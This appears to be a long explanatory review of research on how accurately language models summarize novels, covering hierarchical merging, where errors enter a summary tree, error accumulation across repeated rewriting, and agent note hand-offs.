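These figures are probably too low, since they mostly depend on what a reader chose to mention. They are better for comparing models, because the same person commented on all five summaries of a book.

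Omissions were the most common complaint. Depending on the model, between 33% and 65% of summaries lacked a key event, and 23% of those by GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral left out an important character. A 600-token summary has to drop nearly everything in a novel, so the complaint was about which details the model kept. In Rebecca Ross's *Divine Rivals*, a young journalist named Iris exchanges letters with a stranger called Carver, who turns out to be her rival Roman. GPT-4 Turbo's summary and Mixtral's both mention the letters, but neither reveals that Carver is Roman. One annotator called the missing connection "a huge plot point."

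An omission like this doesn't lower the faithfulness score. GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same as GPT-4 on faithfulness, but 81% of its summaries drew complaints about omissions, compared with 65% of GPT-4's. A model that included only claims that were very likely to be correct could score close to 100% on faithfulness while leaving out half the plot.

Errors in the order of events were less common in the summaries by Claude and GPT-4 Turbo, which used long chunks. Long chunks may help because a model that reads a long stretch of the book can see which scene comes first, while a merge step has to infer the order from summaries that may not mention dates. But these were also two of the stronger models, so chunk length may not be the only reason. The prompts may also contribute to these errors, since they ask for chronological order. For example, one annotator remarked that a book moved back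 and forth between three stories while the summary told them one after another.

### Do models pay too much attention to endings?

Kim and colleagues noticed that the two models with long chunks tended to emphasize the end of a book and neglect its beginning. On *Divine Rivals*, an annotator complained that Claude's summary concentrated on the last few chapters. Ten of the summary's 22 claims are about a battle late in the story or what follows.

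The evidence for this in 2024 was thin. Readers made the complaint about at least 20% of Claude's summaries (about five) and 7.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's (about two). They also made it about one of Mixtral's, which came from short chunks.

A later study with far more data had a similar result. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarize 150 public-domain novels, each in a single call. They then used another model to match each sentence of these summaries, and of the novels' Wikipedia plot summaries, to the chapters it describes. On a scale from 0 at the start of a novel to 1 at the end, the average match is at 0.57 for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.54 for the Wikipedia summaries, so people also lean slightly toward the end.

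That is a small shift in the average, but GPT 5.4's summaries also have a spike at the very end of the book that the human ones lack. The effect seems to come from reading the text, because when the models had only the title and author and relied on memory, the average was 0.53, close to the human figure. Two of the nine models, Llama 4 Scout and GLM 4, did not lean toward the end.

The model that matched sentences to chapters was imperfect, scoring 80 out of 100 against human matches for four novels. Hicke and colleagues measured emphasis rather than accuracy, so a summary that leans heavily toward the ending could still be accurate.

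Merging from short chunks might protect against this problem, because every part of the book gets a leaf summary and the last chapter gets no more space than the first. Neither study tested this, since Hicke and colleagues produced only one-pass summaries and Kim and colleagues never ran the same model with both long and short chunks.

### How an author's Instagram account became a subplot

Kim and colleagues left the dedications, acknowledgments and author biographies in the e-books. This material affected between 19% and 35% of the summaries from each model except Claude, which was unaffected.

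The errors were often easy to spot. Mixtral's summary of *Divine Rivals* ends with the author thanking her literary agent, editors and cover designer. In other cases, a model confused a character with a person named in the back of the book.

In the strangest case, GPT-4 Turbo's summary of *Six Scorched Roses*, a fantasy romance about Lilith and Vale, added four characters who aren't in the book: Alex, a budding Instagram influencer; Jordan, who makes TikTok videos; and Sam and Taylor, who also use social media heavily. The book isn't set in the modern world. Kim and colleagues traced the invention to a brief mention of the author's social media accounts.

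How the program split the books helps explain how this could happen. For some books, it left a final chunk with only a scrap of text about the author or publisher. A model that has to summarize such a scrap as part of a story may make up the story. A later merge step has no information about how much text each summary covers, so it may combine the summary of a whole novel with one based on a few lines of contact details. A cleanup prompt like the one Chang and colleagues used could remove the thanks to the agent, but a model given only the summary couldn't detect that Alex and Jordan don't belong there.

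This problem is easy to prevent by deleting the extra pages before the model reads the book, so a careful user could have avoided some of the unfaithful claims in the 2024 results.

### How much of the error comes from merging?

The study can't show whether repeated merging makes summaries less faithful. The closest comparison is between GPT-4, which built its summaries from about 60 chunks per book, and GPT-4 Turbo, which usually needed two. Both scored about 78% on faithfulness. If repeated merging seriously reduced faithfulness, GPT-4 should have scored much lower.

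This is suggestive at best, since GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are different models. GPT-4 Turbo may be less accurate in general, which could have canceled out the benefit of longer chunks. Longer chunks may also cause errors themselves. GPT-4 Turbo made more plainly unfaithful claims (7.6% versus 4.6%), while GPT-4 made more that were partly right.

Claude's lead is just as hard to interpret. It may have scored higher because it was the only model that could read nearly every book whole, or because it was the best model of the five.

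A better test would run one model on the same books with several chunk sizes. That was possible in 2024, because Mixtral could take in 32,000 tokens at a time, but Kim and colleagues limited it to 2,048 to match the earlier coherence study. They also didn't try incremental updating, so there are no human faithfulness labels to compare with the finding that merged summaries are more coherent. The annotators judged only the final summaries, so it's unclear whether an unfaithful claim started in a leaf or at a merge above it.

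Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* that people who judge a summary from memory can check it only superficially, and that even those who have read the book struggle with fine details. This objection is fair, but it applies less to this study than to some others, because the annotators could search the text and they cited evidence for all but 107 of the 3,158 claims. They would be most likely to miss small errors about details they remembered vaguely and didn't look up. If they missed many of these, the true share of faithful claims would be lower than 73%.

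### What about models from 2025 and 2026?

No one seems to have published claim-by-claim human labels for book summaries written by models from 2025 or 2026. The percentages above are for models more than two years old. Current models would probably do better, but how much better is a guess.

Later studies have mostly replaced the human annotators with models. Deng and colleagues asked eight models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 generation questions about 16 recent novels, with the whole book in the prompt. GPT-4o scored the answers against facts it had extracted from short passages, and its judgments agreed with those of human experts more than 90% of the time. The models had the most trouble with fine details. But each answer covered one question about one part of a book, so the results don't give an accuracy rate for whole-book summaries, and none of the answers involved merging.

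Models show some sign of progress on omissions. Hicke and colleagues found that GPT 5.4's summaries skipped 17% of a novel's chapters on average, compared with 22% for the Wikipedia summaries. But GPT 5.4 wrote longer summaries than most of the other models, which makes it easier to mention every chapter, and a summary can mention a chapter but leave out its key event.

*LongNovel* (2026) is a collection of accurate and inaccurate summaries for testing whether models can detect false statements. It lists the 2024 study as the only earlier collection of its kind with texts as long as 100,000 tokens. Some of its labels come from models that judged other models' summaries, and others come from errors that models inserted into human-written summaries. Two annotators checked 204 of the 600 summaries in the test set. Half of the summaries contain errors by design, so the test set can't show how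 often a current model summarizes a book inaccurately.

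## Where in the tree do errors enter?

Most false claims in merged summaries seem to enter at merge steps. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) traced claims back through the summary trees of 22 novels. About four in five of the false claims whose origin it identified came from a merge step, and the rest from leaves. But the sample was small, and tracing claims can't reveal what a summary leaves out.

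A summary tree can go wrong in four ways:

- A leaf misreads its chunk.
- A merge step repeats an error from a summary it reads.
- A merge step writes something false although the summaries it reads are all true. For example, it may treat two characters as one, reverse the order of events or invent a cause.
- A merge step drops a detail that a later part of the book makes important.

### A small tree with all four errors

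Suppose the novel about Ines is only four chunks long. The model summarizes each chunk separately, merges the summaries in pairs, and then merges the two results.

| Part of the tree | Text | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk 1 | "She's quick and quiet," Tomas told his sister Ines. "Nobody on this coast will catch her." | |
| Chunk 2 | The harbor ledger listed every smuggling run Tomas had made in his fast new boat. Ines burned it. On her way out she dropped a gray glove. | |
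| Chunk 3 | Nine years later, Tomas drowned. Ines still told nobody about the ledger. | |
| Chunk 4 | Corvin, the harbor clerk, laid a gray glove on the table. Ines told him she had burned the ledger, and she went to prison. | |
| Leaf 1 | Tomas tells his sister Ines about the woman he loves. | Misreads the chunk: Tomas means his boat |
| Leaf 2 | The harbor ledger proves that Tomas is a smuggler. Ines burns it and drops a gray glove. | |
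| Leaf 3 | Nine years later, Tomas drowns. Ines has told nobody about the ledger. | |
| Leaf 4 | Corvin, the harbor clerk, shows Ines a gray glove. She confesses to burning the ledger and goes to prison. | |
| Merge A (leaves 1 and 2) | Tomas is in love. When the harbor ledger proves that he is a smuggler, his sister Ines burns it. | Repeats the error from leaf 1; drops the glove |
| Merge B (leaves 3 and 4) | Nine years later, Tomas drowns. Corvin, the harbor clerk, shows Ines a gray glove, and she confesses to burning the ledger and goes to prison. | |
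| Top (merges A and B) | Ines burns the harbor ledger because it proves that her brother Tomas is a smuggler. Nine years later he drowns. Corvin, the harbor clerk, shows Ines a gray glove, and grief for her brother drives her to confess. She goes to prison. | Invents a cause |

The glove looks trivial at merge A because its importance only becomes clear in chunk 4, in the other half of the tree. Ines confesses because the glove proves that she was there when the ledger burned. Without that connection, the input to the top call contains a drowning followed by a confession, and the model gives grief as the reason she confesses.

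A reader of the final summary might wonder why the glove is mentioned. Grief is a more natural motive, so only someone who knew the book would object to it. The error in leaf 1 doesn't show in the final summary, because the top call left out Tomas's love life. Many leaf errors probably disappear this way, since most of what the leaves contain never reaches the final summary.

### Leaves without enough context

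The mistake in leaf 1 resembles one that Wu and colleagues found in a summary of *Pride and Prejudice*. In one passage, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that he wants a dance, but the leaf summary has him asking for "her hand in marriage." Marriage is a reasonable guess from that passage alone, and a much better model might make the same guess in an unfamiliar book.

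Leaf summaries can also add claims that aren't in the chunk. *RAPTOR* (2024), which builds trees of summaries to help models search long texts, includes an example. A summary written directly from passages of an adventure novel describes a character named Ajor as Co-Tan's sister. The passages neither state nor imply this, so the claim is unsupported. It could still be true of the novel, but that can't be checked from the passages alone.

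Some additions come from the model's training. *The Ballad of Songbirds and Snakes* is a prequel to the Hunger Games novels, and one of Wu and colleagues' labelers noticed that the model mentioned characters from the main trilogy who don't appear in the prequel. When Wu and colleagues gave the model a version of *Harry Potter* in which many characters, including Voldemort, had new names, it still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort". The model has the same training in every call, so this kind of error can enter at a leaf or at any merge above it.

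### Errors that arise in merging

Wu and colleagues list their labelers' complaints roughly in order of frequency and severity, and confusion between characters comes first. The model attributed actions to the wrong characters and got relationships wrong. Sometimes it gave the protagonist the name of a minor character or of the author. Wu and colleagues blame misunderstood pronouns and long dialogues, which would cause trouble mainly in leaves. They think that stringing summaries together, which happens only in merges, probably made the confusion worse.

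Their worst-rated sample shows how hard it can be to tell leaf errors from merge errors. In Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant*, Finn dies in a car crash and, as a ghost, watches over the survivors, who include her best friend, Mo. In the model's summary, the crash kills Mo, who later notices her mother standing alone at a wedding. Both statements fit Finn much better than Mo. A leaf summary may have given the wrong name to a narrator who calls herself "I," or a merge may have combined a summary about Mo with one about an unnamed girl who dies. The labelers rated the summary 1.5 out of 7 for accuracy, but that rating doesn't show which of these happened.

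The model can also split one character into two. In Yaa Gyasi's *Transcendent Kingdom*, Gifty's brother Nana becomes addicted to painkillers after a basketball injury and dies of an overdose. In one summary, a brother called Buzz dies of a heroin overdose three months after the parents immigrate, and later Nana is injured and also dies of a heroin overdose. Even if each leaf described its own passage fairly, a merge step would have to identify the two names as one brother and the two deaths as one event.

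The best example of an error that clearly arose in merging comes from news articles. GraphRAG is a Microsoft system that answers questions about large collections of documents. It extracts people, places and other entities from the text, summarizes groups of them, and combines those summaries into an answer. In an example on Microsoft's *VeriTrail* page, the final answer attributes slow car sales in China to the difficulty of repairing electric-car batteries. The last model call made this cause definite and added the location. The closest statement in its input was that such problems "may also contribute" to slow sales, with no mention of China.

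### Are leaf errors repeated higher up?

At a merge step, the model reads only summaries, so it can't check them against the book. If two summaries disagree, it may notice the conflict but can't look up which one is right. If only one summary covers an event and gets it wrong, the model may have no conflict to alert it to the error.

Wu and colleagues found some evidence that problems in leaf summaries carry over into merged ones. When they trained the model further on leaf summaries, labelers usually rated its height 1 summaries higher too. This evidence is weak because the same model wrote both kinds of summary, and the extra training may have made it better at merging. By contrast, a review of *RAPTOR*'s summaries found that invented details were generally minor and did not spread to higher levels.

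Early errors seem to matter more in AI agents that research a question over many steps. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) links later errors to earlier ones that they may depend on. For agents from Google and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others came in the first third of the run, compared with the 33% expected if they were spread evenly.

Early mistakes may do less harm in book trees than in an agent's search. An agent that starts from a false premise may search for the wrong things, but a mistake in the summary of leaf 1 can't change the source text for leaf 2.

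### Details that only matter later

Wu and colleagues point out that mysteries are a problem for hierarchical merging because a clue often looks unimportant until the end. In the small tree, each call's handling of the glove was reasonable given its input. Merge A had to shorten its input, and a dropped glove was the natural detail to cut.

Wu and colleagues also worry about themes that build slowly. A novel might show growing love or resentment through dozens of small moments, each too minor for a chapter summary. The theme could then be missing from the final summary even if it is one of the most important things in the book. Most of this loss happens in the leaves, before any merging. It is also hard to trace the loss to a particular call, since leaving out any one of the moments would be reasonable.

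The size of the cuts makes this easier to understand. OpenAI published its summary tree for *Romeo and Juliet*, and Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the word counts:

| Level | Number of texts | Total words | Average words per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The play | 1 | 25,433 | 25,433 |
| Leaf summaries | 72 | 5,809 | 81 |
| First merges | 7 | 692 | 99 |
| Final summary | 1 | 116 | 116 |

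A first merge here replaces about ten leaf summaries, or 830 words, with one summary of about 100 words. That leaves little room for a detail that takes up one sentence in one of the ten.

Some omissions are more obvious. The labelers reported that one summary of *A Promised Land*, Barack Obama's memoir, never mentioned his presidency. A leaf or merged summary could easily omit this fact if the passages it covers only imply it.

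Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn how to divide up a book instead of following a fixed scheme, which might help with some of these cases. For example, a model that reached the glove in chunk 4 could look up where it came from, which the fixed tree doesn't allow.

### Do earlier summaries help?

In early tests at OpenAI, adding earlier summaries to the input made the model better at predicting the labelers' summaries. Adding the original text of earlier passages worked less well, which Wu and colleagues attributed to the model's short context window.

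The ten or so summaries that fit beside a new chunk cover only about 6,000 tokens of the story, or 5% of a typical book. When they don't all fit, the program removes the oldest first, so the model may have no more information about a character who returns after a long absence than about a new one.

The earlier summaries also contain only what the model kept. If it left out that a scene takes place at a ball, it won't have that information when it summarizes the next leaf. The *Pride and Prejudice* mistake came from a system that already included earlier summaries in the model's input.

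Context also passes only from earlier chunks to later ones. In the small tree, leaf 2 would have leaf 1's summary. Chunk 2 mentions Tomas's fast new boat, so the model might infer that he was never talking about a woman. But no call goes back to correct leaf 1, and merge A would still receive the claim that Tomas is in love. The extra context could also spread the error if leaf 2's summary repeated the claim.

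None of this helps with the glove, because leaf 2 comes before the chunk that makes it important.

### What can existing annotations show?

The annotations from Kim and colleagues and from Chang and colleagues cover only final summaries, so they can't show where in the tree an error began.

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that repeated merging can amplify false statements. They checked the claims in summaries of one novel, separating those that contradict the book from those that simply aren't in it. The distinction is useful, but they too labeled only the final summaries, and call for closer analysis of the intermediate ones.

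OpenAI's labelers came closer to showing where errors enter, because they judged each summary against its direct input. An inaccuracy in a leaf summary therefore means the model misread the chunk, and an inaccuracy in a merged summary means the merge introduced it. At various points the labelers also highlighted the inaccurate spans. Wu and colleagues tried unsuccessfully to use these highlights to improve training, but they did not report the number of errors at each level.

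Readers can also trace errors themselves. In *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), OpenAI invites them to follow events from its published summaries back to the text. Wu and colleagues say this works for a "relatively isolated fact." It's much less useful for a missing theme, because the final summary has no sentence to start from.

### Tracing false claims through the tree

Metropolitansky and Larson automated this kind of tracing. They reran the merges for 22 of the books from the original leaf summaries, because Kim and colleagues had not kept all of the intermediate summaries. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo for half of the books and GPT-4 for the other half.

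Every tree had two merge levels. On average, 67 leaf summaries went into 2.7 first-level merges, about 25 per merge, and one final merge combined the results. The settings were the same as in 2024, so these two models' original summaries probably had two merge levels too, rather than the six that merging in pairs would take.

The VeriTrail method starts with a claim in the final summary and works down the tree. At each level, a language model picks out sentences that support or contradict the claim, then judges whether they fully support it. If a first merge and a leaf summary support the claim but the chunk the leaf summarizes does not, the error entered at the leaf. If none of the first merges support it, the error entered in the final summary.

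The next table covers only false claims that the method correctly flagged and could place.

| Where the error entered | Share of false claims | Average calls per book |
|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 20% | 67 |
| First merge | 47% | 2.7 |
| Top call | 32% | 1 |

A single first merge introduced nearly 60 times as many of these errors as a single leaf. But a first merge has far more to condense than a leaf, and much more of its content reaches the final summary, so the ratio doesn't show that merging is 60 times as error-prone. The leaves may have made many other errors that disappeared during merging, as the details of Tomas's love life did.

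The table also rests on very few claims. Metropolitansky and Larson ran 13 versions of their method and averaged the results, with about 24 false claims per version. Their percentages imply that these all came from the same pool of about 32. They give a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 53% for the first merges, which counts repeated traces of one claim as separate evidence. With 24 independent claims, the interval would be roughly 27% to 67%. It's fairly safe to conclude that merges introduced more of the surviving errors than leaves did. It's much less certain that the first merges were worse than the top call, and the three levels ranked differently in some versions of the method.

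False claims in GraphRAG's answers about news articles followed a similar pattern. Only 15% entered when the model extracted information from the articles, while 41% entered when it wrote reports on groups of related entities.

The method may undercount leaf errors because, once it finds support for a claim, it follows only the summaries that provided the support. To check whether Tomas is in love, it would go from leaf 1 to chunk 1 and never reach chunk 2, where the boat appears. The model doing the checking would then have the same narrow context as the model that wrote the leaf, and might make the same mistake.

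Metropolitansky and Larson found a similar error when they reviewed the method's failures. In one claim, a character named Charlie is eager to reunite with her husband Harry. The evidence showed only that she was eager to see him, but the checking model inferred from this that they were married and accepted the claim.

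## Do errors accumulate as the tree gets deeper?

Errors build up when a language model keeps rewriting its own summaries, but usually not at a steady rate. In experiments with short texts, the first few rewritings often cause most of the damage. Book trees typically have only two or three merge levels, too few to reach any plateau that comes after twenty rewritings. How much error one extra level adds is unknown, because none of the main studies of merged book summaries varies only the depth of the tree.

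### The simplest model

If a claim has the same probability *r* of surviving each rewriting intact, its chance of surviving *k* rewritings is *r*ᵏ. With *r* = 0.95, 86% of claims survive the three rewritings in a tree of depth 2. In a running summary of an average-length book, claims from the opening go through 93 rewritings, and under 1% survive.

The prediction for 93 rewritings is very sensitive to *r*. If *r* were 0.99, 39% of the opening claims would survive.

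The prediction is also poor because a sentence that the model copies word for word during an update is at almost no risk, and because later chunks repeat many facts from earlier ones. If an update drops the name of the hero's sister, the next chapter may supply it again.

The chance that a surviving claim comes through the next rewriting also tends to rise as the fragile claims disappear. A claim that has come through ten rewritings is probably central to the plot, so it is likely to come through the eleventh. In general, the chance of surviving *k* rewritings is *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ, where *r*ₖ is the chance of surviving rewriting *k* for a claim that survived all the earlier ones.

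For example, suppose a third of the claims in a text always survive, and the rest each have an 80% chance of surviving each rewriting. On average, 87% of claims survive the first rewriting. The table compares this text with one in which every claim has an 87% chance of surviving each rewriting.

| Rewritings | Claims left, mixed text | Claims left, same chance for all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 87% |
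| 3 | 67% | 65% |
| 20 | 34% | 6% |
| 100 | 33% | almost none |

The two columns nearly agree after three rewritings but differ greatly after a hundred. The simple model may therefore describe a shallow tree fairly well, but it is useless for a running summary that is rewritten many times.

Claims also aren't lost independently of each other. A model call that cuts a scene cuts every claim about it. This doesn't change the average number of claims that survive, but it makes the number vary more between summaries. One summary may keep nearly all of a subplot while another loses it completely.

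### How much of the loss is unavoidable?

A length limit forces some loss. OpenAI's 2021 system reduced about 120,000 tokens of story to at most 384, too few for any writer to fit everything in. Distortion is avoidable, because the limit never required the model to claim that grief drove Ines to confess. A bad choice of what to keep is avoidable too, since a summary could have mentioned the glove she dropped in a few words and left out something less important.

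A deeper tree doesn't necessarily have to discard more text. For example, a book might have 64 leaf summaries, with every merged summary as long as one leaf summary. Merging eight at a time then takes two levels, each keeping 1/8 of the text, which leaves 1/64. Merging two at a time takes six levels, each keeping half, which also leaves 1/64.

But the model rewrites each surviving claim seven times in the deeper tree and three times in the shallower one. If 98% of the accurate claims stay accurate through each rewrite, 94% of the surviving claims would still be accurate at the top of the shallower tree and 87% at the top of the deeper one.

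But merging eight summaries is probably harder than merging two. If the eight-way merges leave only 95% of claims accurate, the shallow tree's final accuracy falls to 88%, and its advantage almost disappears. Nobody seems to have measured how accuracy depends on the number of summaries in a merge, so it isn't clear which tree is better.

The relation between length and loss is easier to measure. In *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization*, Gong, Sur and colleagues (2026) borrow from the theory of data compression, which studies how short a description can be for a given amount of error. They define "rate" as the length of a summary in words and "distortion" as the share of questions about the original that a reader of the summary gets wrong.

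The passages came from a reading-comprehension collection and were about 5,000 tokens long. GPT-5.2 broke each passage into statements, arranged them from main points to details, and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. Various models then summarized the passages at increasing lengths, and GPT-4.1 mini tried to answer the questions from the summaries.

Gong and colleagues also define an ideal curve for comparison. If every question counts equally and each needs one statement to answer it, including the *k* shortest statements answers *k* questions in the fewest words. With statements of 5, 8, 12 and 20 words, answering one question takes 5 words, two take 13, three take 25 and all four take 45, so each further answer adds more words than the last. This ideal favors short facts over important ones, so they also score the main points and the details separately.

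Real models fell short of the ideal. In summaries of under about 300 words, small models such as GPT-5 nano did about as well as larger ones. Beyond about 500 words, small models gained little from the extra length, while larger models generally gained more. GPT-4.1 mini's summaries led to more wrong answers at some longer lengths. Gong and colleagues suggest that contradictions or invented details in the longer summaries may have confused the model answering the questions.

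This fits the idea that the length limit causes most of the loss in very short summaries, where a better model can do little to help. In longer summaries, the model's own mistakes matter more. However, "hierarchical" in the title refers to how the questions are arranged. The models summarized each passage directly, without merging, so the results don't measure the effect of tree depth.

### A merge can't recover what its inputs dropped

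Information theory has a general result about steps like these, called the data-processing inequality. Let *X* be the book, *Y* the summaries of its parts, and *Z* a merged summary written from *Y* alone. Then

I(*X*; *Z*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*)

where I(*X*; *Y*), the mutual information, measures how much *Y* reveals about *X*. In words, a merge that reads only summaries can't reveal more about the book than those summaries did. If none of them mentions the glove, no prompt and no improvement in the model will let the top call report that Ines dropped one.

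A model may fill in details missing from the text it is summarizing if it learned them in training, as when OpenAI's system replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort". With an unfamiliar book, a model has to guess at the missing material, and a wrong guess turns an omission into a false claim.

The inequality sets a ceiling but doesn't measure how much a merge loses, and a good merge may lose only trivia. It also doesn't prove that a deep tree is worse than a shallow one, because the two trees contain different summaries from the first merge upward. A merged summary can also be much more useful than the 200 leaf summaries below it, since a person can read it in a minute.

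### What did OpenAI find higher up the tree?

The most direct evidence that errors accumulate as summaries are merged comes from OpenAI's labelers, who rated summaries from 1 to 7. They rated full-book summaries significantly lower than the summaries from any single step of the process. Wu and colleagues consider this unsurprising, since the final summary reflects errors from every level.

The two kinds of rating aren't directly comparable, because labelers judged a single step only against its own input but judged the final summary against the whole novel. The gap between the ratings reflects both accumulated errors and content cut to meet the length limits. Wu and colleagues don't give ratings that would separate these two causes.

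Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and just over 15% received a 5. The same labelers gave much higher scores on average to summaries by people who had read the books, so strict rating can't fully explain the model's low scores.

OpenAI first trained its model on only the "first subtree", meaning the opening 10 to 13 leaves of a book and the call that merges them. It then trained on tasks from the whole tree, including the higher merges. Labelers rated the two models' book summaries about the same. On BookSum, the first-subtree model had slightly higher ROUGE scores than the full-tree model (43.2 versus 41.5 on ROUGE-1) but did slightly worse on a measure of similarity in meaning. The last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it.

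On the positive side, a model that had practiced merging only at height 1 could also merge at heights 2 and 3. But practice at the higher levels should have helped, and Wu and colleagues are open about not knowing why it didn't. They suggest several explanations:

- They barely tuned the training settings for their largest model because of the cost.
- Summaries get worse toward the top, so both the model and the labelers had poorer material to work from. Labelers agreed with each other less when the input summaries were less coherent, which makes their choices a weaker guide for training.
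- Only about a third of the training tasks were leaves, although nearly all calls in a real tree are. The best full-tree model had become better at higher merges but worse at lower ones.

None of these fully explains why the last model scored worse at every height. Wu and colleagues couldn't rule out a bug or bad luck.

Wu and colleagues also describe a problem that arises whenever a model works from its own output. The training examples contained summaries by earlier versions of the model, but after each round of training the model wrote somewhat different summaries, so its merge steps received inputs unlike those it had trained on. The mismatch is larger later in the book and especially higher in the tree, because each summary depends on more of the earlier ones. The researchers did not measure this mismatch systematically. It may matter less for the general-purpose models that people now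 prompt to merge summaries, since these have not been trained on one particular kind of tree.

### Were questions easier to answer one level down?

Wu and colleagues also tested how well a separate model could answer questions from the summaries. The questions came from NarrativeQA, a collection based on Wikipedia's plot summaries of books and film scripts. The model read either the final summary or the summaries one level below it, joined end to end. Its answers scored 18.5 on ROUGE-L with the final summary and 21.0 with the lower-level summaries. They also scored higher with the lower-level summaries on three other measures of answer matching.

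Length could explain part of this difference, because the joined summaries are longer than the final one. Each summary, including the final one, can have up to 384 tokens, so three joined summaries can be up to three times as long. The same kind of joined summaries averaged 719 tokens when Wu and colleagues used them for the BookSum test. Even a perfect top merge would have to leave out some answers. Separating the effect of merging from that of length would require comparing summaries of equal length.

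In a smaller experiment, Wu and colleagues reran the whole tree with a question added to the prompt at every step. The model had to answer it or, if it couldn't, summarize whatever was relevant. The researchers checked 100 of the top-level texts by hand. Of the 100 questions, 29 were clearly answerable from these texts, compared with 10 from the ordinary final summaries. Counting partial answers and answers a reader could infer raises the figures to 37 and 22.

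The tree had the same structure as for the ordinary summaries, but nearly three times as many answers survived. So neither the number of levels nor the length limit can explain all the answers missing from the ordinary summaries. The model left many of them out because nothing in its input marked them as important. The sample was small, and the researchers themselves judged the answers, but the difference is large.

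### What happens after a hundred rewritings?

Experiments with short texts can isolate the effect of repeated rewriting, because researchers can have a model rewrite its own output as many times as they like. The process resembles the game of telephone.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate texts of 100 to 200 words out of English and back 100 times. The prompt asked for a faithful translation and never for a shorter text, so any lost or altered facts were avoidable. Another model scored each English version by splitting it into claims and checking them against the original.

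The damage from repeated translation depended heavily on the intermediate language. Llama 3.1 8B kept most facts in the news articles when translating through French, but its accuracy fell more than four times as steeply through Thai. One article originally described a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After 100 round trips through Thai, the article described a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation for an accident and explosion involving a large rock.

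In chains that passed through four other languages in each round, accuracy had fallen to 0.054 out of 1 by the tenth round. It was only slightly lower at the hundredth, at 0.04, because it was already close to zero.

A chain can also stabilize while most of the text is still accurate. Mohamed and colleagues had a model repeatedly translate 30 articles into French and back, with its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, set close to zero. Accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady. The model had probably reached a version that it translates back into nearly the same words, so further rounds did no harm. At a temperature of 1, accuracy kept falling.

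Translation is an unusual kind of rewriting, so Mohamed and colleagues also asked models to rephrase 30 articles while preserving their full meaning. Accuracy declined more steadily than it had with translation and showed no clear sign of leveling off after 100 rounds. All of these models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters. Today's best models would probably introduce fewer errors per round.

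Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied a task closer to summarization. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 pieces of information in it. They gave the article to Gemini 3.0 Flash and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent, then passed its output to a fresh call with the same instruction, and so on. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps each.

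On average, 8.8 of the 26 items (34%) survived. Nearly all of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the number stayed close to nine. If items had kept disappearing at the average rate of those steps, only about one chain in eight would have had any left at the end.

The text also shrank to about 50 words, a quarter of its original length, so the final version contained slightly more items per word than the original. Most of the loss therefore came from shortening. The model had no length limit, but telling it to pass on "the important parts" encourages it to cut.

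Some kinds of information lasted far longer than others. The name of the city always survived. Half of the quotations, percentages and statements of opinion were gone within one to three steps, and half of the hedges, such as "likely to increase", were gone after one. This real experiment shows the same pattern as the mixed text in the earlier table, where some items are almost safe and others vanish immediately.

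At the end of each chain, Ghafouri and Ferrara asked the model to write up the message for a human reader. The count rose only from 8.7 items to 8.8, because the model could not restore facts that were no longer in the text.

### Do rewritten claims become more certain?

Dropping a hedge can turn a true claim into a false one. A councilman in the library article argues that the budget is "likely to increase," but a later version might report the increase as fact. The GraphRAG answer about car sales in China contained the same kind of error.

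However, models don't always make claims sound more certain. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly confident, and rated them from 0 to 10 for assertiveness. The initial scores ranged from 2.4 to 7.2. After 100 steps, the tentative versions had become more confident and the confident ones less so, and all ten scored close to 4.4.

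*From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that when models paraphrased medical texts and then kept paraphrasing their own output, a growing share of the results expressed more certainty than the original. The share that expressed less certainty stayed roughly flat, and was under 15% for four of the five models. This may be compatible with models drifting toward a moderately confident style, since that drift would mostly make careful medical writing more certain.

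Other changes kept building over all 100 steps. Ghafouri and Ferrara also started from a balanced account of three views about data privacy. The views disappeared early, and on average fewer than one of the three remained at the end. But language that recast the material as a framework, with "pillars" or "principles," increased gradually throughout the chain. So the text can keep changing after the number of surviving facts levels off.

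### What do these chains imply for books?

The early steps are the ones that matter for a tree, because a tree of depth 3 writes each claim only four times. By then, half or more of the hedges and quotations in the library article had gone. Readers have reason to be especially wary of how certain a merged book summary sounds and of how it attributes statements and beliefs.

The plateau may not carry over to a running summary. In the telephone experiments, the model received nothing new after the start, so the text could settle into a stable form. But a running summary has to take in another chunk at every update. Once it reaches its maximum length, adding new material means removing old material, which may include facts that would have survived a telephone chain.

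The texts in these experiments were also very short. A 195-word article can't be used to test whether a summary keeps a detail that becomes important only 300 pages later. Experiments with AI agents come closer to testing this.

### Why do agents lose track of their own work?

An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, such as web searches or code edits. Its history eventually becomes too long for the context window, or long enough to make the model less accurate. Many systems then use a model to replace the history with a summary from which the agent continues, a step called compaction. If the agent works long enough, later summaries include material from earlier ones, much as in incremental updating.

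Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text-based games with hidden rules to measure what such summaries lose. In one game, the player must discover that two of four lamps show the correct settings for two dials. Eight agents play in turn, with one life each. When its life ends, an agent writes a note of up to 300 characters for the next one, based on the note it received and its own experience. For comparison, a single agent plays eight lives and keeps its full history.

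A designer could state the rules of every game within the 300 characters. With such a note, the weakest model in the study won 96% of its lives, compared with under 1% without one. So if an agent's note fails to convey the rules, the length limit isn't the cause.

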